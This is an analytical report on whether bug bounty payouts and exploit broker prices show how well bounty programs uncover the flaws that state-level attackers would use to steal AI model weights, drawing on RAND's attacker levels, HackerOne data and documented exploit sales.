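# Bug bounty payouts and exploit broker prices as evidence about attackers who target AI model weights

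## What is being compared, and what is the comparison meant to show?

A bug bounty is a standing offer, usually from a company, to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its products so that the company can fix them. An exploit broker also pays outsiders for flaws, but resells them to customers, mostly governments, who intend to use the flaws and need them to stay unfixed. Companies and some brokers advertise their prices, and the brokers' prices, which run to millions of dollars, are often far higher. Both kinds of price seem to be evidence about attackers. If nobody claims a large reward, the system may be hard to break into, but if a broker offers much more, the reward may be attracting flaws other than the ones attackers would use.

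The attacker considered here is a state, or something with a state's resources, that wants to copy an AI developer's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The question is what bounty payouts and broker prices show about a bounty program's chance of uncovering the flaws that such an attacker would use in the system where the weights are kept.

### From a flaw to a working attack

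A case from September 2026 illustrates most of the terms. *BlueMoon Exploit Kit Chains Recent Chrome, Windows Zero-Days* (Arghire, 2026) reported that several espionage groups had adopted BlueMoon, a ready-made package of attack code aimed at Google's Chrome browser and Microsoft's Windows. *4 Spy Groups Used BlueMoon on Chrome, Windows in One Week* (Jungco, 2026) reported that four espionage groups used it within one week.

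A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should prevent. For example, a mistake in Chrome might let a web page run its own commands on the visitor's computer. An exploit is working code that uses one or more vulnerabilities to gain access or control. In *Crash (exploit) and burn*, a study of how governments acquire hacking tools, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) explains that after finding a flaw, a developer must determine whether it allows anything useful, whether the code works reliably or might alert the target, and which versions of the product it works on. Her interviewees estimated that the whole job takes six to eighteen months of full-time work for a widely used product.

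An attacker often needs an exploit chain, several exploits used in sequence, to get from first contact to the goal. Chrome, for example, runs web pages inside a sandbox, a walled-off compartment, so an intruder who takes over a page still cannot read the rest of the machine. In a typical chain against a browser, the first exploit runs code inside the sandbox and the next uses a flaw in the operating system to get out. DeSombre Bernsen writes that by 2025 attackers often needed a chain to achieve anything against a modern business system.

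A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker of the product does not know about, or an exploit for one. An n-day is a vulnerability that is public knowledge, usually with a fix that some users have not installed. A zero-day becomes an n-day once it is public. After Google and Microsoft publish fixes for the flaws in a kit like BlueMoon, the kit works only on computers that have not been updated. Several parties can hold the same zero-day, as when four groups had the same kit in the same week. Holders sometimes share a source, and sometimes a second party independently finds a vulnerability that someone already holds, which is called rediscovery.

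The word "bug" can also mean several different things. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, distinguish a candidate report, which is a suspicion that a flaw may exist; an accepted vulnerability, which the software's maintainers have confirmed; an exploitable vulnerability, which has a credible path of attack; and, last, an exploit chain. They object that public debate treats counts of all four as economically equivalent. A thousand reports to a program may include no confirmed vulnerabilities.

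### How a bounty works, and how a broker works

Suppose an outside researcher finds a flaw in Chrome and takes it to a bounty program. The company has already published rules on which products and kinds of flaw qualify, and roughly how much each kind is worth. The researcher submits a report with steps for reproducing the flaw and often a proof of concept, a small program that demonstrates it. Staff at the company then check that the flaw is real and hasn't already been reported, judge how serious it is, and write, review and release a fix. Pesoli and colleagues estimate the costs of these stages separately. The first checks take skilled people's time for every report, including worthless ones, while the later stages take time only for genuine flaws. The company sets the payment mainly by the severity of the flaw and the quality of the evidence, and a person who reports the same flaw second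 usually gets nothing. In return, the researcher normally keeps the flaw secret until the fix is out. Many companies run their programs through platforms that recruit researchers and handle reports. According to DeSombre Bernsen, one such platform, HackerOne, had around 600,000 users in 170 countries in 2020.

The same researcher could go to a broker instead. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) defines brokers as those who buy vulnerabilities or pieces of exploits from researchers and sell them to governments or other clients. Researchers use them because government buyers are hard to reach without an existing contract or an acquaintance in the right office. A broker either posts a price list on a website or tells researchers privately that a customer wants a way into a particular product. The buyer's side tests the exploit, the parties agree on a price, and the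 researcher hands over the code and stays silent about it. The broker then sells it to a government, to a firm assembling an exploit chain, or to another broker, and each reseller adds a margin. A former official of the US Office of the National Cyber Director told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who does not know the going rate might sell a good flaw for $100,000, and that the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million for it. After these resales, the final buyer often does not know who found the flaw, and the researcher does not know how many governments have it. Other customers pay a flat yearly fee for everything a supplier finds.

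Some exploits reach brokers through insider theft, without a researcher ever choosing between a broker's offer and a bounty. In February 2026 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, a Russian broker. According to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*, the people and firms involved had offered rewards for exploits of US-built software, and the broker had also acquired at least eight tools that their maker intended only for the US government and select allies. It resold them to "at least one unauthorized user", in the Treasury's words as quoted in Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026). In October 2025, a former employee of Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris, had pleaded guilty to selling a Russian broker at least eight exploits stolen from the company.

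A listed price is what a buyer publicly says it will pay for an exploit, and it is usually a maximum. A realised price is what a seller actually received, which outsiders learn only from court records, leaks and official statements. *Hacking Team* (Tsyrklevich, 2015) uses leaked emails from the spyware company of that name to reconstruct how it bought zero-days. Many sellers would deal only with governments and turned the company away, so its suppliers tended to be small and unestablished. The realised prices in those emails therefore come from only part of the market, and probably not the most expensive part.

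### Model weights and the people who might steal them

The weights of a leading AI model are the product of enormous computing power, a great deal of data and many refinements of method. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only computers, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a description of the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The stolen copy also runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. A state that stole the weights would therefore save most of the cost of catching up and gain whatever military or intelligence value the model has, and no company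 could switch its copy off.

RAND sorted the operations that might target AI model weights into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The figures for each level are upper limits, because the level covers operations roughly as capable as the one described, or less capable.

| Level | Kind of operation | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
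| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but real access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications |
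| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The top two levels, OC4 and OC5, involve spies and people who carry out physical operations as well as hackers. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most. Below, "well-funded attacker" means an attacker at OC4 or OC5.

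These definitions have remained in use since 2024. RAND revised the report in June of that year, but only to add acknowledgments, correct formatting and add to an appendix. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study about protecting research ideas, reproduces the five levels unchanged. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) uses the same framework to draft requirements for a data centre that could plausibly withstand the top level. Who can reach a given level may change, however. In the essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous.

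Comparing these budgets with exploit prices requires care. An OC4 team's $10 million, spread over a hundred people for a year, comes to $100,000 each, which might not even cover their pay. The team would struggle to buy a multi-million-dollar exploit chain from that sum, while an OC5 team could easily afford one. But the budget covers a single operation and excludes what the attacker already owns. RAND warns against assuming that an attack must cost, say, $500,000 because that is the price of a Chrome flaw. States build up such capabilities in advance and use them repeatedly, so another attack costs them much less than the price of the tools.

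### Attacker coverage

To say whether a bounty program helps against a particular attacker takes a measure that refers to that attacker. Attacker coverage is the share of the flaws a given attacker would use that a program brings to the defender in time to fix them:

attacker coverage = (flaws the attacker would use that the program surfaces in time) ÷ (all the flaws the attacker would use)

Suppose an attacker would use ten flaws to reach a developer's weights. The developer's bounty program receives 200 valid reports in a year, and three of them identify three of those flaws, so coverage is 30 per cent. The other 197 reports may well have protected the company against other attackers, but they do not count toward coverage.

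The defender can count the reports it receives but cannot see the attacker's list of flaws, so it has to estimate indirectly how much of that list the reports cover. The list also varies with the attacker, because a lone professional with $10,000 and a state agency would not pick the same ten flaws. A report that arrives after the attacker has stolen the weights adds nothing. If the attacker already has a flaw, a bounty hunter who reports it has normally rediscovered it.

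Coverage also differs from the probability of keeping the attacker out. In a chain like BlueMoon's, fixing the Chrome flaw breaks the attack even if nobody has noticed the Windows flaw. This helps the defender until the attacker takes another Chrome flaw from stock. But an attacker needs only one complete route, which may not involve an unknown flaw, because well-funded attackers can also bribe staff, steal passwords or use n-days.

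### The two inferences

Imagine that an AI developer offers a very large reward for flaws that would expose its weights, and that a year goes by with hardly any reports. The comforting reading of that year goes like this:

1. The bounty is high.
2. So skilled people search the system and report what they find.
3. So the flaws that attackers would use get reported, which is to say that attacker coverage is high.
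4. So when few reports arrive, few such flaws remain, and security is strong.

The second step assumes that money attracts the right people and that they have enough access to search. The third assumes that the flaws they find are the ones attackers would use. The last treats an absence of reports as a finding, which assumes that people searched hard and found nothing.

A pessimist can start from the other set of prices and reason in the opposite direction:

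1. Brokers pay far more than bounties do.
2. So people who find the best flaws sell them to brokers.
3. So the best flaws never reach the bounty, and coverage against a well-funded attacker is close to zero.
4. So few reports, or even many, say nothing about whether such an attacker could get in.

This argument holds only if the broker and the company are bidding for the same thing, and finders are able and willing to sell to the higher bidder. Rediscovery must also be rare, since a flaw that one person sells in secret may still reach the company through somebody else. The argument is appealing partly because the talent pool is small. Security experts whom DeSombre Bernsen interviewed thought that thousands of people worldwide could probably find zero-days and write exploits for them, but that only a few hundred at most could learn to do it well. If most of those few hundred sold to brokers,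 the hundreds of thousands of accounts on a bounty platform would offer little reassurance.

Both inferences use a price to predict where flaws end up, but one implies that attacker coverage is high and the other that it is near zero. At most one can be right about the same attacker and the same system. The answer may also differ between Chrome, which anyone can download and examine, and an AI developer's internal software, which outsiders may never see.

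## How much do bug bounties pay, typically and at most?

People quote three figures for what a bug bounty pays, and they can differ more than a thousandfold. The advertised maximum is the most a company offers for the worst kind of flaw. The typical payment is what an ordinary valid report earns. The yearly total is everything the program pays out in a year, so it rises when more people send in reports, even if no report earns more.

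The comforting inference above starts from a high bounty, which in practice means a high advertised maximum, since companies announce that figure. But a large offer draws skilled people only if they expect to collect it, so it matters how often companies pay close to the maximum.

### What an ordinary report earns

According to HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), the roughly 1,950 bounty programs on its platform paid $81 million in the year to June 2025, and the average bounty was $1,090. The next edition (HackerOne 2026) gives a total of $89.1 million for 92,194 valid reports in the following year. That is $966 per valid report, compared with $954 the year before, so the increase in the total came almost entirely from a larger number of reports. Both per-report figures are lower than the average bounty, presumably because some valid reports earn nothing.

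The $1,090 is a mean, which a few very large payments can pull up, so the typical report probably earns less. The most commonly reported flaw in the 2025 data was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's script in another visitor's browser. Programs paid $8.4 million for 13,197 valid reports, or about $635 each. Code injection, which can let an outsider run commands on a company's server, earned about $1,645 per report. These sums are reasonable for a few hours or days of work, but far too little for the six to eighteen months that DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated it takes to develop a working exploit against a widely used product.

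The money is also spread very unevenly. The average researcher in HackerOne's data earned $39,500 over twelve months, while the median researcher earned $13,800 and the top earner $1,079,738. Ten programs paid $21.6 million of the $81 million total, and the hundred largest paid $51.4 million. The other 1,850 or so paid the remaining $29.6 million, an average of about $16,000 each for the year.

The three figures are easily mixed up, as one table in the 2025 report shows. HackerOne labels the table as bounty payouts by industry, and lists an average of $488,467 for a critical flaw at a cryptocurrency company, with a 95th percentile of $2 million. But according to the same report, all cryptocurrency programs together paid $953,505 that year, which is less than two payments of that average size. The table almost certainly lists the most that programs offer, and HackerOne's description of the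 2026 edition refers to "maximum bounties".

In the table, the median software company on the platform offers at most $3,000 for a critical flaw, the median internet company $9,000 and the median cryptocurrency company $60,000. Even at the 95th percentile, a software company's maximum is only $20,800. Most companies with a bounty program therefore don't offer enough for the comforting inference to apply to them.

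### The largest programs

Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). That is about $7,900 per report, or about seven times HackerOne's average bounty. The largest single award was $200,000.

Microsoft's total bounty payouts have grown for several years. SecurityWeek reports roughly $13 million a year from 2020 to 2023 and $16.6 million the following year, and Microsoft (2025) reported $17 million for the year after that. But the number of people sharing the money rose faster in the latest year, from 344 to 562, and average earnings fell from $49,000 to about $35,000 per person. A researcher deciding whether to spend a year on Microsoft's products would care more about that fall than the record total.

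Microsoft's payments also differ from its offers. SecurityWeek reported in August 2025 that the company was offering up to $5 million in rewards for its 2026 research challenge. According to eSecurity Planet, live hacking events, including Microsoft's Zero Day Quest contest, added $2.3 million to the year's payments. HackerOne warns its customers that a difference between advertised and actual rewards erodes researchers' confidence. eSecurity Planet also reports that a bug hunter using the name Nightmare Eclipse published working zero-day exploits, alleging that Microsoft had mishandled reports and withheld payment.

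Google's total is similar. It paid more than $17 million in 2025, a record and over 40 per cent more than in 2024, according to Pesoli and colleagues.

Apple advertises far more for a single report than Microsoft has recently paid for one. In October, Apple (2025) announced that it was doubling its top award to $2 million. The award is for an exploit chain that, like commercial spyware, can take over an iPhone remotely without its owner tapping anything. According to its published reward table, Apple adds 50 per cent if the flaw is new in a test version of the software, and 100 per cent if the attack also defeats Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who expect to be targets of spyware. Both bonuses together would bring the award to $5 million, and Apple reserves the right to add more.

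The same table shows that the maximum reward rises steeply as an attack gets further. For an attack that starts with a malicious web page in Safari, Apple's browser, running code inside the browser's sandbox earns up to $10,000. Breaking out of the sandbox raises the maximum to $300,000, and taking control of the kernel, the core of the operating system, raises it to $1 million. A capable researcher may have only the first step after months of work, and the maximum reward for that step is one per cent of the maximum for the complete chain.

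Nobody is known to have collected Apple's top award. Between 2020 and October 2025, the company paid over $35 million to more than 800 people, or roughly $44,000 each. Its announcement mentions several awards of $500,000 and none larger, although the maximum was then $1 million. Apple also said that no one had ever shown it a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, the check that Mac computers run on downloaded programs, or broad unauthorised access to iCloud, its online storage service. It now offers $100,000 for the Gatekeeper bypass and $1 million for the iCloud access.

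### What OpenAI pays, and for what

OpenAI opened its bug bounty program in 2023 with rewards from $200 to $20,000 (ITPro, *OpenAI to pay up to $20k in rewards*). In March 2025, it raised the maximum to $100,000 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings" (OpenAI, *Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). The program covers the company's infrastructure as well as its products.

OpenAI next changed its payouts in November 2026, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). It now pays up to $30,000 before bonuses for a critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT or the interface through which other companies use its models, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. Bonuses for a well-documented report and for researchers with a good record can bring the total to $172,000.

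OpenAI's basic maximum had not changed since March 2025, despite the headline figure of $172,000. The midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws, however, more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting a decision and topped up awards from the previous 30 days to match. These increases matter more to most researchers than a higher maximum would have, because they can expect to find an ordinary critical flaw now and then but may never find an exceptional one. The most OpenAI will pay is still less than a tenth of Apple's top award.

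AI companies also pay for evidence that a model misbehaves, such as a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI at first excluded such findings from its bounty program. The company explained that these problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

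In March 2026 OpenAI opened a separate program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for risks of abuse and harm that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The technology journalist Tom Quinn reported a maximum payout of $7,500. Jailbreaking ChatGPT produces forbidden answers but brings an attacker no closer to copying the model's weights, which stay on OpenAI's servers, and someone who has already stolen the weights has little need for jailbreaks.

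HackerOne counted 210 per cent more valid AI-related reports in its 2025 edition than a year earlier, and programs paid 339 per cent more for them, but few of these reports can have had much to do with the systems where developers store weights. About a third of the increase concerned safety, such as unethical uses of a model, and much of the rest concerned attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* mentions a maximum of $30,000 for flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which is also a product that customers use rather than a system for storing weights.

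### How AI-written reports changed the prices

Anyone can now ask an AI model to look for flaws in software and write up the results. In 2026, this led several bug bounty programs to cut their rewards, restrict who can take part or stop paying. Two different problems prompted these decisions.

One was the cost of checking worthless reports. In the cost model of Pesoli and colleagues, the expense of validation is the number of reports multiplied by the hours each one takes and the hourly cost of the person checking. Dividing by the number of reports that turn out to be genuine gives

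checking cost per genuine flaw = (hours per report × hourly cost) ÷ (share of reports that are genuine)

If checking a report takes two hours at $100 an hour, a program spends $400 on checking per real flaw when half the reports are genuine, and $4,000 when one in twenty is. The higher figure is nearly four times HackerOne's average bounty, and neither includes the cost of paying the researcher or fixing the flaw. Two hours may be too low for serious flaws, because security leaders HackerOne surveyed in 2026 reported an average of 30 hours to validate a critical finding.

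The maintainers of curl, an open-source data transfer tool that much other software relies on, ended their paid bounty after low-quality and AI-assisted reports overwhelmed the people checking them, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. They still accept reports through other channels, so anyone who wants a flaw fixed can report it. Ending the payments removes the incentive to submit many machine-written guesses in the hope that one will pay, but the maintainers may also lose researchers who did careful work for the money.

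The other problem was too many genuine flaws. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that notable organisations published in July 2026. That was about five times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with strong hacking abilities. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 and credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 bugs for a single release.

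On HackerOne, the number of valid reports awaiting a fix rose 131 per cent between 2024 and 2026, even though companies cut the average time they take to resolve one from 135 days to 62. A company that already has more real flaws than it can repair gains little by paying for another routine one.

The sharpest cuts came at the Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne program for flaws in open-source software. According to CIS, HackerOne first paused new submissions because researchers were finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. Lyons (2026), in *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*, then reported new prices in May. The reward fell from $9,250 to $2,257 for a critical flaw, from $4,429 to $1,009 for a high-severity flaw, and from $1,843 to $297 for a medium-severity flaw. At least one researcher who had submitted a medium-severity flaw months earlier received the new rate,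 the opposite of how OpenAI treated its pending reports.

These cuts also affected serious findings. A critical flaw in a widely used open-source component could be valuable to a state, and the program that buys such flaws for defensive use now pays about a quarter of what it used to.

Other companies changed the terms on which they pay. GitHub, the code-hosting service, split its program into a public and a private one after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). Google adjusted its Android and Chrome rewards to focus on the most valuable categories of flaw, which Pesoli and colleagues interpret as a response to changes in the supply and quality of reports. In October, Microsoft (2026) began classifying reports across its programs as "Complete" or "Not Complete".

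Several of these companies now also pay more for proof that an attack works. OpenAI's new multiplier raises the payout for a reliable proof of concept. Apple favours working exploits over theoretical flaws, and has built markers into its software that let it confirm automatically how far an attack got. Such demonstrations take little time to check, so they avoid most of the cost in the formula above.

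This does not mean that bounty hunters as a group are earning less. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, said that payments to researchers were 26 per cent higher in the first half of 2026 than a year before, and that growth sped up in the third quarter. She expects it to become harder to earn money from routine findings. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 68 per cent of researchers said AI had pushed them toward more complex flaws with higher bounties.

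If that shift continues, bounty hunters will spend more of their time on the kind of flaw that a well-funded attacker might use. So far, the evidence for the shift is mostly what researchers report about themselves. The average payment per valid report on HackerOne rose by only about one per cent in the year to June 2026. A large shift toward expensive flaws would probably have raised it more, although low-paying AI-assisted reports could be holding the average down.

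The table below sets ordinary rewards beside the largest ones. Apple's average is per person, and one person may have sent several reports.

| Program | Ordinary reward or average payment | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| All programs on HackerOne | $1,090 per bounty (year to June 2025) | Median offer for a critical flaw: $3,000 in software, $60,000 in cryptocurrency |
| Internet Bug Bounty | $297 for a medium-severity flaw | $2,257 for a critical flaw (formerly $9,250) |
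| Microsoft | About $7,900 per eligible report (year to June 2026) | $200,000 (largest award paid that year) |
| OpenAI, security flaws | Up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| Apple | About $44,000 per researcher (2020 to October 2025) | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses; largest awards Apple has mentioned: $500,000 |

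## How much do exploit brokers and governments pay?

HackerOne publishes average bounty payouts and Apple publishes a running total, but brokers rarely disclose what sellers receive, so the prices paid are public for only a few deals.

The pessimistic inference above starts from the claim that brokers pay far more than bounties do. In most documented sales, the seller received between $40,000 and $900,000 for one exploit, much less than the highest advertised price of $20 million. These sale prices are many times an ordinary bounty, but they overlap with the largest awards that Apple has mentioned.

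### Advertised prices

Brokers used to quote prices only in private. In November 2015 Zerodium, a broker that sold to governments, published a price list. Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* quotes Zerodium's chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, joking that the first rule of the business was "to never discuss prices publicly". Zerodium raised its maximum prices several times over the next four years. CyberScoop reported that in September 2019 it offered $2.5 million for a chain of exploits that takes over an Android phone without any action by the owner, which was the first time it had priced Android above the iPhone.

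Crowdfense, a broker based in Dubai, has since offered much higher prices. In 2024 it announced a $30 million budget for buying exploits, according to SecurityWeek, and a new price list. Its highest offer was $9 million for an exploit chain that takes over a phone through a text message.

| Target | Zerodium, 2015 | Zerodium, 2019 | Crowdfense, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Up to $500,000 | Up to $2 million | $5 million to $7 million |
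| Android phone | Up to $100,000 | Up to $2.5 million | Up to $5 million |
| Chrome browser | Up to $80,000 | Up to $500,000 | Up to $3 million |

Dellago, Simpson and Woods (2022), in *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers*, found that such listed prices were rising by about 44 per cent a year. At that rate, a price doubles in just under two years and grows sixfold in five. The table shows similar growth, although it mixes prices from two brokers. Between 2015 and 2024, the top price for an iPhone exploit rose by about 37 per cent a year and the top price for a Chrome exploit by about 54 per cent.

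Prices may have risen because phones and browsers have become harder to break into, so a working exploit chain takes more flaws and more labour, or because more governments are bidding. Price lists alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. A broker can also announce a higher maximum price without expecting to pay it often, because the announcement attracts sellers and press coverage and costs nothing until someone offers a qualifying exploit.

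The largest public offers came from Operation Zero, the Russian broker that the US Treasury later sanctioned. In September 2023 it offered between $200,000 and $20 million for some mobile phone exploits, according to *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* in Zero Day, a newsletter on hacking and espionage. The top of that range is a hundred times the bottom, so a seller could learn very little from it about what a particular exploit would fetch. The Record's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker for buying cyber tools* adds that Operation Zero marketed its goods to customers outside NATO, did not tell software makers about the flaws it bought, and let customers use them for any purpose, including ransomware.

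*Treasury sanctions Russian zero day broker accused of buying exploits* (2026) reported that Advance Security Solutions, a firm that opened in the United Arab Emirates in 2025, also offered up to $20 million. Its alleged founder had previously worked with Operation Zero. Operation Zero's Russian owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, also set up a company in the Emirates, expecting to do business in Asia and the Middle East. He probably did so partly to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026).

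The United States sanctioned all three firms on 24 February 2026 (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*, 2026). Americans generally may not do business with them, so both $20 million offers now come from buyers that many researchers cannot legally sell to. Crowdfense's iPhone price is a better guide to what a seller might hope for, and is 2.5 to 3.5 times Apple's top award before bonuses.

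The Treasury said that Operation Zero had also sought ways to extract "sensitive data uploaded by users" of applications such as large language models, as quoted by The Hacker News (2026). Those methods would expose what customers type into a chatbot. Copying the model's weights would be a different task, and none of the price lists described here includes it.

### How a sale is paid

The fullest record of ordinary deals is still the email archive of Hacking Team, the Italian spyware company whose purchases Tsyrklevich reconstructed. One of its suppliers was Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer who had earlier reported dozens of flaws to programs that get them fixed. Between October 2013 and April 2015, he sold Hacking Team three exploits for Flash, then a widely used browser plug-in, for $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000.

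These sales were non-exclusive, so Toropov could sell the same code to others. He asked about three times as much for an exclusive sale. Another broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, charged a much smaller premium for exclusivity, pricing one Firefox exploit at $105,000 for a sole buyer and $84,000 otherwise. Because a non-exclusive exploit can be sold more than once, the price one buyer pays can understate what the seller earns from it. If Toropov sold the first exploit to three customers, he earned about as much as he would have from an exclusive sale.

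The buyer's main worry is that the software maker will fix the flaw soon after the sale. Contracts therefore spread the payment over several months and stop it if a fix comes out. Toropov received $20,000 at once for his first exploit, then $15,000 and $10,000 in the following months. For exploits priced above $40,000, Netragard, an American broker, took 50 per cent of the price at the start and 25 per cent in each of two later instalments. Vulnerabilities Brokerage International proposed half at the start and the rest in four monthly instalments.

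Suppose that in any month there is a chance *p* that the maker fixes the flaw. Under Netragard's schedule, if the instalments fall a month apart, a seller can then expect

expected payment = price × [0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − *p*) + 0.25 × (1 − *p*)²]

For a $100,000 exploit with a 10 per cent monthly chance of a fix, the seller's expected payment is $92,750. If the chance is 30 per cent, it falls to $79,750. The risk of a fix passes from the seller to the buyer after the first two months.

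Toropov's exploits show how uneven that risk is. Adobe, which made Flash, fixed the third within a month of the sale, and he replaced it free of charge. Hacking Team paid $40,000 for the second, which remained unknown to Adobe for about eighteen months, until someone leaked Hacking Team's emails.

Asking prices were also negotiable. Netragard asked $100,000 for an exploit against Adobe Reader and accepted $80,500. When Hacking Team found that the code failed on the latest version of Windows, the developer offered to add support for that version for another $30,000. Vulnerabilities Brokerage International lowered its price for a Windows exploit from $150,000 to $95,000, but Hacking Team apparently still did not buy it. Tsyrklevich warns that developers have a reason to quote high prices and that many of the exploits brokers offer never sell.

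Hacking Team found it cheaper to hire a researcher than to buy finished exploits. It paid Eugene Ching, a researcher in Singapore, about $60,000 a year, plus a bonus of about $20,000 when he delivered an exploit that escaped browser sandboxes on Windows. Netragard's price for a comparable exploit, without exclusive rights, was roughly $90,000 to $120,000.

The emails also suggest that exploits can sell for more than price lists show. Netragard's head, Adriel Desautels, told Hacking Team that an exclusive iPhone exploit could cost more than a million dollars. Zerodium's first price list, published later, had a standing maximum of $500,000. Desautels also said he had trouble finding iPhone exploits to sell because their developers often had their own buyers. VUPEN, a French supplier, reserved its iPhone exploits for certain customers, who Tsyrklevich presumes were high-paying government agencies.

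### What governments have paid

In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007), the security researcher Charlie Miller gave one of the first accounts of selling an exploit to a government. One US agency offered him $10,000 for a Linux exploit. Another agreed to $80,000 on condition that the exploit worked against a particular version of Linux, but eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. The agencies' initial prices differed eightfold, and Miller had no published price to compare them with.

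Five years later, *Forbes* reported that a broker known as the Grugq had sold an iPhone exploit to a US government contractor for $250,000. He took a 15 per cent commission, which would have left the developer $212,500.

The FBI made the largest documented payment for a single capability. In 2016 it was fighting Apple in court over an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It paid $900,000 for a way into the phone, the *Washington Post* reported in 2021. The seller was Azimuth, an Australian firm that later became part of Trenchant. The FBI had the phone and needed only to get past the passcode, whereas brokers' top prices are for taking over a phone remotely. The FBI therefore paid more than Zerodium's standing offer at the time and got a less powerful capability, probably because it needed one particular phone opened quickly.

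Budgets give a rough idea of how many vulnerabilities governments buy. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked and the *Washington Post* published, the US National Security Agency (NSA) set aside $25.1 million in 2013 for covert purchases of software vulnerabilities. That would buy about 250 at $100,000 each, or about 25 at $1 million each. Microsoft's recent bounty spending is not much lower, at $20 million a year, but it bought 2,531 reports. The NSA was buying, or expected to buy, far fewer flaws at a much higher price each. The $25.1 million excludes flaws that the agency's own staff found and any that the CIA, the FBI and the armed forces bought.

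Governments can also obtain valuable exploits without outbidding anyone. At the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, a researcher won $200,000 in 2018 for an exploit chain that took control of an iPhone through its browser. *MIT Technology Review* later reported that China had used the exploit to spy on Uyghurs. A few weeks after the contest, Zerodium's top offer for an iPhone exploit chain was ten times the prize, but that chain had to work without any action by the phone's owner.

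Other government contracts are of little use for pricing exploits. States pay millions for finished spyware systems, which come with training, support and a set number of targets, and they also hire contractors to break into particular organisations. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that money pays for the exploits.

### Eight stolen exploits

The best evidence of what a broker pays comes from the prosecution of Peter Williams, the former Trenchant employee who sold his company's exploits to Operation Zero. Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency and became Trenchant's general manager in 2024. He had full access to the company's secure network, which was not connected to the internet, and carried the exploits out on a portable drive.

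According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he stole and sold at least eight "cyber-exploit components" between April 2022 and August 2025, under contracts worth up to $4 million, and received $1.3 million. That gives two averages:

- promised: $4 million ÷ 8 = $500,000 per component
- received: $1.3 million ÷ 8 = $162,500 per component

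Prices for three of the eight contracts are public. *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, also in Zero Day, takes them from court papers. Williams signed the first contract in April 2022 for about $240,000. He agreed to sell another item for $2 million in December 2023 and the last for $500,000 in June 2025. These total $2.74 million, so the other five contracts averaged about $250,000 each.

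The terms resembled Hacking Team's. Operation Zero paid an initial sum after confirming that the code worked, and promised more if it kept working. In one contract, Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month. For the last item, he was to receive $300,000 initially and then two payments of $100,000. He collected the $300,000, but the FBI confronted him in August 2025, before the final payment was due.

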